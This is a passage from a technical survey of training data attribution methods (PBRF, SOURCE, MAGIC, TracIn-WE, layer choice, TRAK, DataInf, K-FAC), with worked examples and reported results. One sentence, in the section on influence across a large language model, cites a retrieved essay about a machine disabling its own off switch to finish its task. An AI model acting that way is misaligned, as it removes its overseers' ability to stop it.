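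In the one-weight model stopped at w = 0.3, with no damping, the PBRF lowers w by 0.14 when (1, 1) is removed, close to the influence estimate of 0.117. *Steering by Influence* (2026) emphasises that an influence function computed with damping and the Gauss–Newton Hessian is exactly the PBRF's derivative at zero.

Bae, Ng and colleagues compared influence estimates on MNIST with retraining from scratch, continued training and the PBRF. The table gives the Spearman correlations with the change in test loss.

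| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

They conclude that influence functions are not inherently fragile and give accurate answers to a different question. That diagnosis is fair, but the agreement with the PBRF is less impressive than it seems, because they built the PBRF with the same simplifications as the influence formula. The comparison therefore tests only the two calculation errors. For a developer who wants to know what retraining would do, the relevant results are in the first column, and they are no better than chance.

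Bae, Ng and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't rely on the new definition. They continued training twice, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference, which cancels most of the effect of extra training. For a fully connected network on MNIST, this raised the Spearman correlation with influence estimates from −0.14 to 0.53. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, it rose from 0.24 to 0.52. Unfinished training probably caused some of the failures reported in 2020, though much disagreement remains.

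The PBRF is most clearly useful as a target for testing algorithms. An engineer who improves a solver or a Hessian approximation can optimise the PBRF directly and check whether the scores get closer to it, without training thousands of networks. The PBRF also works for finding wrong labels. On a tenth of MNIST with 10% of the labels corrupted, ranking images by self-influence computed from the PBRF put over 80% of the wrong labels in the first 20% of the list. The only baseline was inspecting images at random, so the experiment doesn't show an advantage over ranking by training loss. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the PBRF to define what its scores estimate.

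### SOURCE: approximating the training run

The PBRF explains what existing scores mean, but it doesn't predict the result of leaving an example out of training. A method that predicts this has to account for the training run. Hara and colleagues' SGD-influence follows the run step by step, which requires the parameters from every step. SOURCE, the 2024 method from Bae and colleagues, divides the run into a few segments and treats the average Hessian and gradients as constant within each one.

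This turns thousands of matrix multiplications into a short formula. Within a segment of K steps, an example's average gradient gets the same weight that links TracIn to influence functions, (1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ along a direction with curvature σ. Each later segment multiplies the resulting parameter shift by its own factor e^(−ηKσ), the fraction that survives. With η = 0.1 and a later segment of 20 steps, 61% of the shift survives along a direction with curvature 0.25, but only 0.03% along one with curvature 4. SOURCE adds up the surviving shifts from all segments and takes the dot product of the sum with the test example's gradient.

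With a single segment, the formula behaves much like an influence function with damping λ = 1/(ηK), where η is the learning rate and K is the number of training steps. A developer can therefore calculate a suitable λ instead of guessing. For 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, λ is 0.1.

The experiments used six checkpoints grouped into three segments and approximated the curvature with EK-FAC. This takes six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC, because every checkpoint needs its own curvature estimate and training gradients. A variant that averages the parameters within each segment takes three times as much.

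Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on tasks ranging from small regression problems to fine-tuning GPT-2. For each task, they trained networks on 100 random subsets of the data, repeating the training on each subset between 5 and 100 times to average out the noise. SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task when each method used a single training run. When they averaged each method's scores over ten runs, it came first on every task except CIFAR-10, where it was still best at choosing images whose deletion flips a prediction.

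Using segments, SOURCE can also attribute a prediction to an early stage of training. In one test, a network trained first on digits rotated by four different angles and then on digits rotated by a fifth, and the task was to find which first-stage images affected the final network. Influence functions cannot represent two stages, so Bae and colleagues had to pool the data from both when testing them. SOURCE did better, and in this and other difficult settings its scores from one run usually beat the other methods' averages over ten runs.

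### MAGIC: differentiating through the actual run

SOURCE estimates an average over the many orders in which training could have drawn its batches. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) instead predict how changing the training data would change one particular network, which they call single-model attribution. They fix the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice, so only the training data can change the result, and noise between seeds no longer limits how accurate a prediction can be.

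MAGIC gives each training example a weight, which is 1 in the original run and 0 if a developer removes the example. The test loss f is then a function of all the weights, and its derivative with respect to them is called a metagradient. The predicted loss after removing a group is

f(original run) − Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ, summed over the removed examples i.

MAGIC finds these derivatives by working backwards through the training steps, as Hara and colleagues did. Its calculation includes the optimiser's running averages, so it doesn't assume plain gradient descent. It saves only some of the network's states and reruns short stretches of training to recover the rest.

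In the three-step run used to illustrate TracIn, this method predicts that leaving out (1, 1) raises the test loss by 0.037, and the true rise is 0.039. For (2, 2), the predicted rise is 0.222 and the true rise is 0.275. The derivative is exact, so all of the error comes from the linear approximation.

On real networks, that error was small. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared predicted and actual losses. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, against about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned through a small set of added weights, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions also had the right size, whereas those of TRAK and EK-FAC were of the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's accuracy declined as the removed share grew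 to 20%, because the straight-line prediction has to extrapolate further from the original run.

These figures aren't comparable with an LDS from an ordinary test, in which random variation between runs lowers every score. Fixing the seed removes that variation, and TRAK and EK-FAC were not designed to predict the outcome of one particular run. The result still matters to the dispute that began in 2020, because it shows that a deep network can respond to small removals in a nearly linear way, which agrees with the small linearisation errors of 2022. The failure of earlier scores therefore doesn't mean that first-order estimates are hopeless. A developer who wants to predict the average result over new seeds can average MAGIC's predictions over several runs, which takes several times as much compute.

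The method works only if training is smooth, meaning that a slight change to an example's weight changes the derivatives only slightly. Many standard training recipes fail this condition, and *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which developed the underlying algorithm, modifies them to meet it. Ilyas and Engstrom found a simpler workaround: train for a few hundred steps first and start attribution from there. The scores then omit whatever the network learned from those first steps.

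The larger obstacle is that MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for each test example, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. For one CIFAR-10 test image, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on an A100 GPU, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But their running time hardly grows with more test images, while MAGIC's grows in proportion, so all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would occupy the GPU for more than three months.

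*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to avoid this by recovering the metagradients of many test examples together from compressed versions. The amount of computation is less of a problem when there is only one quantity to explain. *GUILD* (2026) applies MAGIC to imitation learning, in which a model learns from recorded demonstrations. It scores every demonstration by its effect on a single measure of performance in the target setting, and uses the scores to guide which demonstrations to collect next.

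## The dispute since 2022 over which layers to use

A developer who decides against using the last layer, but lacks the compute to calculate gradients for the whole network, has to choose another part of it. In 2022, Yeh and colleagues recommended the word embedding layer, at the opposite end of a language model. In 2025, Vitel and Chhabra tested that advice on larger models and usually got better results from the attention layers in between.

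### Cancellation and "shared logic"

The argument against using the last layer starts with what Yeh and colleagues call cancellation. When many training examples use the same weight, some may push it up and others down, so the weight hardly moves. Each example's gradient on that weight can still be large, and these gradients enter every attribution score, which makes it harder to pick out the examples that mattered.

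This cancellation is easiest to see in a bias, because every example uses the bias. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, with half the squared error as its loss and all three parameters starting at zero. One training example has the input (1, 0) and the label 1, and the other has the input (0, 1) and the label −1. Their gradients, in the order w₁, w₂, b, are (−1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 1). The dot product is −1, all of it from the bias, so TracIn counts each example as an opponent of the other. But their updates to the bias cancel at every step, so the bias stays at zero and the model fits both labels through w₁ and w₂. The model would also fit the first label if trained on that example alone, so removing the second example does not change the final prediction for the first.

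Yeh and colleagues measure the effect with a cancellation ratio. For a set of weights W,

C(W) = Σ η_c Σ ‖∇L(zᵢ, W_c)‖ / Σ ‖W_c₊₁ − W_c‖,

where the inner sum runs over the training examples i and the outer sums over the checkpoints c. The top adds up the lengths of all the per-example gradients, and the bottom is the distance the weights actually moved. In the toy model, a step along the two summed gradients gives a ratio of 1 for w₁ and an infinite ratio for b. Real training averages gradients over a batch, which inflates the ratio, so it is only useful for comparing parts of the same network.

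The first test used a small convolutional network that sorts AG News stories into four classes with 87% accuracy. Apart from its embeddings, the network has 21,222 parameters, of which 102 are biases. The gradients on the biases added up to slightly more than the gradients on all the other weights, but the biases moved only about a sixth as far, so the cancellation ratio was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the weights. Dropping the biases from TracIn improved its results in case deletion. Removing proponents lowered the test score by 0.065 instead of 0.036, and removing opponents raised it by 0.046 instead of 0.011. The later experiments leave the biases out.

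The "shared logic" argument applies the same reasoning to layers. Near the input, each example uses weights that few others use, such as the embedding of a rare word. By the last layer, the network has reduced every text to the same few features, so all the examples affect the same weights. The table gives the measurements for each layer of the AG News network, including the average cosine similarity between two test examples' gradients. Each deletion figure is the change in the probability of the correct class, averaged over different numbers of deleted examples.

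| | First layer | Second | Third | Last | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.035 | 0.075 | 0.21 | 0.23 | not given |
| Cancellation ratio | 1,863 | 2,019 | 3,126 | 2,966 | 2,368 |
| Change after deleting proponents | −0.077 | −0.075 | +0.012 | −0.016 | −0.065 |
| Change after deleting opponents | +0.045 | +0.022 | +0.006 | −0.032 | +0.046 |

The first two layers clearly give better proponents than the last two, but it is much less certain that cancellation is the reason. The ratio doesn't rise steadily, since the third layer has more cancellation than the last, and the comparison covers only four layers of one small network.

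The similarity figures also support the argument less well than they seem to, because gradients that point in similar directions reinforce each other. For many gradients of equal length with an average cosine of c, the length of their sum is about √c times the sum of their lengths. This factor is 48% for the last layer and 19% for the first, which would mean more cancellation in the first layer. The similarities come from test examples and the ratio from training examples over a whole run, so the two needn't agree. But rising similarity shows that examples share weights, not that their effects on those weights cancel.

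### Scoring through the word embeddings

BERT-Base's embeddings, one list of numbers per token, hold 23 million weights, far more than the last layer of a classifier. Yeh and colleagues made it manageable by noticing that a text's gradient is zero for every token the text doesn't contain. Their method, TracIn-WE, therefore needs only the tokens that the two texts share:

TracIn-WE(z, z_test) = Σ ∇L(z, θ_w) · ∇L(z_test, θ_w), summed over the shared tokens w,

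where θ_w is the embedding of token w. As in ordinary TracIn, the score is then added up over checkpoints. A shorter version keeps only the ten positions in each text with the largest gradients.

This score depends on context as well as on matching words, because the gradient on a word's embedding has travelled back through every later layer. Yeh and colleagues wrote sentence pairs for MNLI's implication task that all contain the word "not". For two pairs in which "not" negates "like" ("I do not like him" and "I do not like to read"), the gradients on "not" had a dot product of 0.34. The dot product was −0.05 when the second pair instead used "not only", which negates nothing, and −0.12 when it used "not" as a negation but had the opposite label.

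The score can also be broken down by word, unlike last-layer scores. One training comment in a toxicity dataset told its reader that they were "too lazy" to fix something and finished with a demand to "end it". The comment was an opponent of two test comments. The word "lazy" contributed −7.6 of the total of −9.2 for one, and "end" contributed −3.12 of −3.45 for the other.

Texts with no words in common can still get a score, because models like BERT add a start token and an end token to every input. In two examples where the texts shared only those tokens, texts with similar meanings scored 1.15 and unrelated texts scored −0.05.

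For the main experiments, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models and picked 30 to 100 test examples per task. For each test example, they deleted the top-scored training examples and retrained ten times after each deletion. On the two smaller tasks, they deleted 10 to 100 of 50,000 training examples. The first number in each table cell is the change after deleting proponents, and the second is the change after deleting opponents. The "word overlap" score keeps last-layer TracIn's error term but replaces the similarity of the activations with TF-IDF, a standard measure of shared words that gives more weight to rare ones.

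| Task and model | Last-layer TracIn | Word overlap | TracIn-WE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, BERT-Small | −0.013 / +0.023 | −0.067 / +0.063 | −0.100 / +0.149 |
| AG News, BERT-Small | −0.021 / +0.028 | −0.090 / +0.072 | −0.166 / +0.130 |
| MNLI, BERT-Base | +0.006 / +0.026 | −0.004 / +0.005 | −0.198 / +0.169 |
| Toxicity, RoBERTa | +0.001 / +0.003 | −0.001 / +0.006 | −0.030 / +0.033 |

(The MNLI row uses the ten-position version of TracIn-WE.) On the three BERT tasks, TracIn did much better with the word embeddings than with the last layer. Last-layer influence functions and representer points did about as badly as last-layer TracIn on the two tasks where they were also tested. On toxicity and AG News, even counting shared words beat the last-layer methods. Counting shared words failed on MNLI, where a single negation can reverse the label, but TracIn-WE still worked there, so it must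 be picking up more than vocabulary.

The RoBERTa result is weaker than the paper's wording suggests. With RoBERTa, which has the same basic design as BERT but a better training procedure, the gap between the two versions of TracIn shrinks to about 0.03. The standard deviations of those four figures are between 0.014 and 0.022, so the difference could be due to chance.

A more practical test used 40 toxicity mistakes in which the model had been unsure. Removing 50 opponents chosen using the embeddings and retraining fixed a mistake 73% of the time, compared with 33% for opponents chosen using last-layer influence functions. Retraining without removing anything fixed 30%, so the last-layer scores contributed almost nothing.

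The paper's appendix supports a simpler explanation than cancellation for the last layer's poor results here, which is that a few badly fitted examples dominate the lists. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found the same problem with film reviews. For 39 of the 40 toxicity test comments, the same training comment appeared among the 20 strongest proponents or the 20 strongest opponents. On average, 49 of the top 100 examples by last-layer TracIn were also in the top 100 by the size of the training example's error alone, and only 22 were in the top 100 by similarity of activations.

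The results of the test without shared words are harder to reconcile with the cancellation account. Yeh and colleagues restricted the candidates to the 5,000 training comments with the least word overlap with each test comment. When training updated the embeddings as usual, no method found examples whose removal had the expected effect. They then froze the embeddings during training, reasoning that this would keep words with similar embeddings similar. With frozen embeddings, TracIn-WE did best, with scores of −0.018 and +0.026, compared with −0.006 and +0.010 for last-layer TracIn. Excluding the start and end tokens and other common tokens eliminated this advantage.

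But frozen embeddings don't move, so their cancellation ratio is infinite, yet they gave the best scores. TracIn-WE can't have been tracing influence that passed through the embeddings in that experiment. It seems more likely that the gradient at the bottom of the network is useful because it summarises how all the layers above respond to a text. The recommendation could be right even if the reason given for it is wrong.

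On the AG News network, comparing one pair of texts took about 50 times as long with TracIn-WE as with last-layer TracIn, though still less than a thousandth of a second. Yeh and colleagues warn that their findings about the last layer may not hold for text generation, or when fine-tuning changes only that layer. In the BERT experiments, every rival method used the last layer, so the results support "first is better than last" but don't test the layers in between.

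### Four language models, layer by layer

Vitel and Chhabra examined those layers in RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. They used eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that includes MNLI. For each task they took up to 4,500 training examples, flipped 20% of the labels, and fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, in this case in the attention layers. They then scored every training example by its average influence on 500 validation examples, removed the lowest-scoring 30%, retrained, and recorded the best test accuracy. They repeated this with ten random seeds.

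They computed the scores separately for the embeddings, four equal blocks of attention layers, and the classification head, which is the last layer. They used TracIn at a single checkpoint, the cosine similarity of gradients, and DataInf, which approximates influence functions and was designed for LoRA. The table gives win rates for Mistral 7B. A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons, on the same task and seed, in which one set of layers led to higher accuracy than another.

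| Layers of Mistral 7B | TracIn | Cosine | DataInf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.50 | 0.58 | not feasible |
| Attention 1–8 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Attention 9–16 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Attention 17–24 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Attention 25–32 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Classification head | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The first half of the network did well and the end did badly. Qwen's best results also came mainly from the early and middle blocks. On RoBERTa, however, DataInf worked best on the last six attention layers, and TracIn worked best on the embeddings, as the 2022 paper had advised. The embeddings also did well on Mistral, where the ten-position version of TracIn-WE had a win rate of 0.58, nearly matching the best attention block. The head gave the worst or nearly the worst results in almost every case.

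Cancellation did not explain these differences. Vitel and Chhabra computed the cancellation ratio at a single checkpoint, dividing the summed lengths of the gradients by the length of their sum, so their figures are much smaller than those from 2022. Embeddings had the least cancellation in each of the three models they report. On Mistral, the ratio was 3.5 for the embeddings, about 16 to 18 for the attention blocks and 20.5 for the head. Yet the first attention block did at least as well as the embeddings, despite having five times as much cancellation. Across three models and every method, the Spearman correlation between the ratio and final accuracy was between −0.4 and 0.3, and on Mistral it stayed between −0.1 and 0.1.

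One problem is that a ratio for a whole layer hides differences between individual weights. Most embedding weights belong to words that few examples contain, and these weights show no cancellation. The weights for frequent words can show a lot of cancellation, but they barely affect the layer's total.

Vitel and Chhabra also prove a theorem against the rule of leaving out weights with high cancellation. It concerns one mislabelled and one clean training example, a weight θ with little cancellation, and a weight ω on which the two examples' gradients cancel almost completely. For some validation example, including ω in the TracIn score widens the gap between the two training examples' scores.

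Suppose the mislabelled example has gradients of −1 on θ and −3 on ω, and the clean one has gradients of 2 and 3. If a validation example has a gradient of 1 on both weights, θ alone gives scores of −1 and 2, a gap of 3. Including ω gives scores of −4 and 5, a gap of 9. The gradients on ω cancel because they point in opposite directions, which is also what separates a bad example from a good one.

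This counterexample disproves a universal rule but shows little more. If the validation example's gradient on ω is −2 instead of 1, the scores become 5 and −4. The gap is again 9, so the separation is just as good by the theorem's measure, but the mislabelled example now looks helpful. Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that including ω can also narrow the gap. The weak correlations are better evidence against the ratio than the theorem is.

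For Llama-3.2 1B, no choice of method and layers did clearly better with averaged scores than removing 30% of the data at random. In spotting duplicate questions, random removal reached 80.2% accuracy, while the best averaged score reached 77.5%. Vitel and Chhabra suspect this is because the model has only 16 layers. In a follow-up, they used only the LoRA matrices in two middle layers where the scores had caught the most flipped labels, and a cosine score then ranked somewhat ahead of random removal on average. However, they had picked those layers using the true labels, which a developer with a noisy dataset wouldn't have.

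### Votes instead of averages

The head's poor results depend on how one combines the scores. Averaging over 500 validation examples lets a few very large scores decide the outcome. Vitel and Chhabra tried a form of voting instead. For each validation example, they ranked the training examples and gave 30 votes to the one with the lowest score, 29 to the next, and so on down to zero. If the scores came from several layers, they did this separately for each layer. They used only validation examples that the model already classified correctly, and removed the training examples with the most votes.

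On Mistral, this raised last-layer TracIn from rank 12 to a tie for rank 1 with several other configurations. The table shows the results on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Random removal gave 76.9%, and removing all the examples with flipped labels, plus enough clean ones to make up 30%, gave 87.1%.

| TracIn scores from | Averaged | Voted |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 79.4% | 82.2% |
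| Attention 1–8 | 80.4% | 83.5% |
| Classification head | 71.0% | 83.8% |
| All layers | 72.1% | 84.4% |

So the head did contain the information needed to find bad labels, but averaging had hidden it. With voting, TracIn's win rates across the six parts of Mistral were all between 0.73 and 0.83, and the choice of layer hardly mattered any more. The problem with averaging was probably, again, a small number of examples with huge gradients. Cosine similarity ignores the length of gradients, so voting should have helped it less, and on Mistral voting made it worse everywhere except in the head. Voting also leaves out misclassified validation examples, but this doesn't explain the improvement, because a second scheme that left them out but added up complete rankings helped the head very little. On RoBERTa and Llama, voting lowered accuracy on some tasks, most often CoLA, where the task is to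 judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

Using whole-network gradients does not automatically fix the last-layer problem. In the "all layers" row, averaged TracIn scores from all of Mistral's layers came within about a point of the head-only accuracy on each of the eight tasks. Presumably the head's gradients were so large that they dominated the total, which can make a plain dot product over every layer little different from a last-layer score.

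### Why the two results can both stand

The two papers' experiments measure different things, although their titles contradict each other. To change one prediction, Yeh and colleagues deleted at most 100 of 50,000 training examples on the smaller tasks and checked a single test example. Vitel and Chhabra deleted up to 1,350 of 4,500 examples to clean a dataset, then checked average accuracy on a task.

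A method can be good at tracing a single prediction and mediocre at finding wrong labels, or the reverse. A training comment containing "lazy" may matter a lot for a test comment containing "lazy" and not at all for the rest of the test set. TracIn-WE is sensitive to that kind of link, but averaging over hundreds of validation examples removes most of it. A wrong label does harm whatever words surround it, so a score that ignores vocabulary can still find it.

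The training also differed. The 2022 BERT models learned new embeddings in the main experiments, but the 2025 models' embeddings stayed frozen, so Vitel and Chhabra computed gradients for embeddings that fine-tuning never changed. That may have put the embeddings at a disadvantage, although the earlier test without word overlap suggests that frozen embeddings can still give useful scores.

Where the papers overlap, they mostly agree that ordinary last-layer scores do badly and that the embeddings are a good choice for TracIn on a RoBERTa model. They disagree about the cancellation ratio, and the later paper has better evidence on it. Neither paper includes the experiment that would decide between first and middle layers for explaining a prediction. That experiment would delete the training examples that a transformer's middle layers select for one test example, then retrain the model.

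In an appendix on text generation, Vitel and Chhabra used Qwen and Mistral models fine-tuned on grammar and arithmetic exercises, and checked whether the highest-scored training examples belonged to the same category as the test example. Early layers did poorly, the last attention layers usually dropped off again, and the best results tended to come from around layers 20 to 24, out of 28 in Qwen and 32 in Mistral. These are later than the best layers for cleaning labels on the same two models, so the best layers depend on the task even within one paper. The test checked only whether categories matched and involved no retraining.

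### Influence across a large language model

Before the 2025 comparison, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) measured how influence was distributed across the layers of a much larger model, with 52 billion parameters. The researchers computed influence functions over many layers and split the scores of the top training sequences by layer. Averaged over queries, the influence was spread almost evenly from the bottom of the network to the top.

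For individual queries, influence was spread less evenly across the layers. When the model completed a famous quotation, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*, or a simple fact, the influence came mostly from the upper layers. For mathematics, programming and translation, it came mostly from the middle layers. Prompts that had the model play a role also drew mainly on the middle layers, with some influence from the lowest and highest layers. A model with 810 million parameters showed roughly the same pattern, but less consistently.

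The researchers then recomputed the scores using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. One query was the sentence "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index". The top sequences for the upper and lower thirds both contained the phrase "Consumer Price Index". The top sequence for the middle third did not contain that phrase, but discussed consumer confidence, the trade deficit and personal income. For a query in which the model plays a superintelligent AI, the top sequence for the upper layers was a management text with the words "survive and thrive", while the top sequence for the middle layers was an essay about a machine that would disable its own off switch to complete its task.

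They concluded from this that scores limited to the final layer probably miss important patterns of influence. That seems right, and it fits the known tendency of last-layer scores to be higher for texts that continue with the same token. Lower-layer scores tend to be higher for texts that share words, which is also a reason for caution about TracIn-WE, since it can only compare words that two texts have in common.

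This evidence supports using the middle layers less strongly. The recomputed scores covered only the 10,000 sequences that had ranked highest with the full set of layers, and the judgment that the middle layers found more abstract matches comes from reading those sequences. An even spread of influence across layers also doesn't show that every layer's scores are equally accurate. A text about trade deficits may look like a deeper match than one that repeats "Consumer Price Index" but have less effect on whether the model completes the sentence correctly.

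Sindlinger and colleagues have since built a test that could check this. They remove every training sentence with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun, train a second model on the rest, and keep only the test cases that the full model gets right and the second model gets wrong. A good method should rank the removed sentences highly for those cases. Their results suggest caution about judging influence by how relevant a sentence looks. For facts learned from Wikipedia, such as a country's capital, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and only 19% mentioned both. They used the test to compare ways of approximating the curvature, but it would work equally well for comparing layers.

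## Scores from the whole network: compressed gradients and approximate curvature since 2022

Scores from the whole network are hard to compute because each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, and the Hessian has that number squared. Recent methods shorten the gradients, simplify the Hessian, or do both. In practice, "whole network" usually means the linear layers inside the transformer blocks. Liu and colleagues, like Sindlinger and colleagues, leave out the embeddings and the output matrix, so recent methods often omit the layer that the old shortcut relied on.

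### Shortening the gradients

Random projection replaces a gradient with a much shorter list of numbers, each a sum of the gradient's entries with random signs. Every gradient gets the same signs. Suppose two gradients are (1, 2) and (2, 1), so their dot product is 4. If the first and second entries get the same sign, both gradients become 3 or both become −3, and the product is 9. If the signs differ, one gradient becomes −1 and the other becomes 1, and the product is −1. The two cases are equally likely, so the average product is 4, the original dot product. The average is correct because products of matching entries keep their value, while products of different entries are equally likely to be added or subtracted and so average to zero.

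One random sum is far too noisy, so the method draws k of them and averages the products. The typical error is then about 1/√k times the product of the two gradients' lengths, however many parameters the model has. With k = 4,096, the cosine similarity is typically off by about 0.016. Larger training sets produce higher chance scores. Among five million training examples with no real similarity to the test example, the highest score would be about 0.08, and real but weaker matches would rank below it.

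The random matrix can itself be too big. One feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, so 2.4 million weights. A matrix that shortens its gradient to 4,096 numbers has 9.7 billion entries, or 39 GB. The remedy uses the product structure of a linear layer's gradient, G = Σ gₜaₜᵀ, where aₜ holds the layer's inputs at token t and gₜ the loss derivatives at its outputs. Each of these lists gets its own small random matrix:

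P_g G P_aᵀ = Σ (P_g gₜ)(P_a aₜ)ᵀ.

If both matrices have 64 rows, the result again has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, but the two matrices together take up only 1 MB. Software can shorten the lists before multiplying them, so it never has to build the full gradient.

This saving adds noise in some cases. Suppose two one-token examples have identical inputs to the layer but orthogonal output derivatives, so the true dot product of their gradients is zero. The single large matrix would typically give an error of 1/64 of the product of the gradients' lengths. The pair of small matrices would give an error of about 1/8, because the examples differ only in the part that P_g projects, and P_g has only 64 rows. Real gradients sum over many tokens and layers, which averages out some of this error.

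Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) proposed LoGra, which projects gradients in this way, in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* They wanted to credit or pay the people whose data trains a language model. In their retraining tests, LoGra was about as accurate as methods that needed more computation. Adding a small matrix B to the layer, so that it computes Wa + P_gᵀBP_a a, gives the same compressed gradient. When B is zero, the model behaves as before, and the gradient with respect to B is exactly P_g G P_aᵀ.

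The low-rank matrices that LoRA adds for fine-tuning have a similar shape and also shorten the gradients. At rank 8, the GPT-2 layer has 30,720 trainable weights instead of 2.4 million. Scores from these weights cover all of the fine-tuning but none of the pretraining, as with the last layer of a frozen network.

TRAK, the 2023 method from Park and colleagues, applies a dense random projection to the full gradient and then borrows a formula from logistic regression. Near its trained parameters, a network's output is roughly a linear function of those parameters. The output's gradient then plays the role that the input features play in logistic regression, where statisticians have had an accurate formula for removing one example since 1981. In simplified form, the TRAK score is

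φ(z_test)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) (1 − p).

Here φ is the compressed gradient of the model's output, Φ stacks these gradients for all the training examples, and p is the probability the model gives to the correct label of z. The matrix ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian and is only k × k. The factor 1 − p gives low scores to examples the model fits, as in Koh and Liang's digit classifier. TRAK averages over several trained models to reduce the noise between training runs.

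On CIFAR-10 and on a sentence-pair task with BERT-Base, TRAK matched the LDS of datamodels, which fit their scores to thousands of retrained networks, and was 100 to 1,000 times faster. It was about as fast as TracIn and much more accurate. Its lead over influence functions is harder to interpret because the influence-function baseline used only the last layer.

### Keeping a few directions, or swapping an average

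*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) approximates the Hessian H by keeping only the directions with the largest curvature, positive or negative. Arnoldi iteration finds these directions by starting from a vector b and computing Hb, H²b and so on. Each multiplication by H stretches the vector most along them, so combinations of a few hundred such vectors approximate them well. The procedure needs only Hessian-vector products. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) reports typical settings of 200 dimensions for the search and about 50 directions for the final approximation.

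Each gradient then shrinks to about 50 numbers, and inverting the Hessian only requires dividing each number by the curvature in its direction, so LiSSA is unnecessary. Each direction still has one entry per model parameter, so storing 50 of them takes 25 GB for GPT-2 small. On MNIST, random projection needed considerably more dimensions than Arnoldi iteration to recover the Hessian's largest eigenvalues.

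Those may be the wrong eigenvalues to recover. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the Hessian's largest eigenvalues correspond to the smallest eigenvalues of its inverse, so the method keeps the directions with the least weight in the influence formula. In the earlier two-weight example, the full formula gave −1.75, but keeping only the steeper direction gives +0.25, which misclassifies an opponent as a proponent.

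DataInf, from Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, avoids inverting a matrix altogether. It approximates each layer's curvature by the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the training examples, where gᵢ is now example i's gradient on that layer, and adds damping λ. The correct next step would be to invert this average. DataInf inverts each example's matrix separately and averages the inverses, because a matrix of the form gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI has a simple inverse. As Schoenegger and Roth (2026) set out in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, applying the result to a vector v gives

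(1/(nλ)) Σ [v − (v · gᵢ)gᵢ/(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)].

This takes only dot products, and Kwon and colleagues report that it is orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. But the average of the inverses can be far from the inverse of the average. Suppose one training example in 100 has a gradient of length 10 along some direction, the others have no gradient along it, and the damping term λ is 1. The average curvature is 1, so the correct damped inverse is ½. In DataInf, 99 of the 100 inverses equal 1, so the average is 0.99. When few examples have a gradient along a direction, DataInf can hardly shrink that direction, however large those gradients are, and the scores stay close to a plain gradient comparison.

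The distortion may be milder with LoRA, where the layers are small, but Kwon and colleagues' tests can't show how much it matters. The tests measured whether the method finds mislabelled examples and whether examples of the same class get higher scores. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that few quantitative measures of usefulness exist.

### Two small matrices for each layer

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps much more of the Hessian. Martens and Grosse designed it in 2015 to speed up training, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* later used a refined version, EK-FAC, to compute its scores. K-FAC produces a manageable matrix in three steps.

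First, the Gauss–Newton Hessian replaces the true Hessian. It includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the parameters. For cross-entropy, it equals the average of (gradient)(gradient)ᵀ when the labels are sampled from the model's predicted probabilities instead of taken from the dataset. Second, K-FAC ignores curvature between layers, so it can treat each layer separately.

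The third step gives the method its name. At a single position, a linear layer's gradient is gaᵀ. Written out as one long list, it is a ⊗ g, where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of a by the whole of g. The layer's curvature is therefore

E[(a ⊗ g)(a ⊗ g)ᵀ] = E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ],

where E is the average over the data. K-FAC assumes that the layer's inputs and output derivatives are statistically independent, which allows it to average them separately:

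E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ] = A ⊗ S.

The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so multiplying a gradient matrix G by the inverse Hessian only requires computing S⁻¹GA⁻¹. The table shows the difference for the GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, using four-byte numbers and ignoring biases.

| | Full curvature of the layer | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices | one, 2.4 million × 2.4 million | 768 × 768 and 3,072 × 3,072 |
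| Memory | 22 TB | 40 MB |
| Operations to invert | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ |

At 10¹⁴ operations per second, the full inverse for this one layer would take about 36 hours, and the two small inverses would take less than a millisecond.

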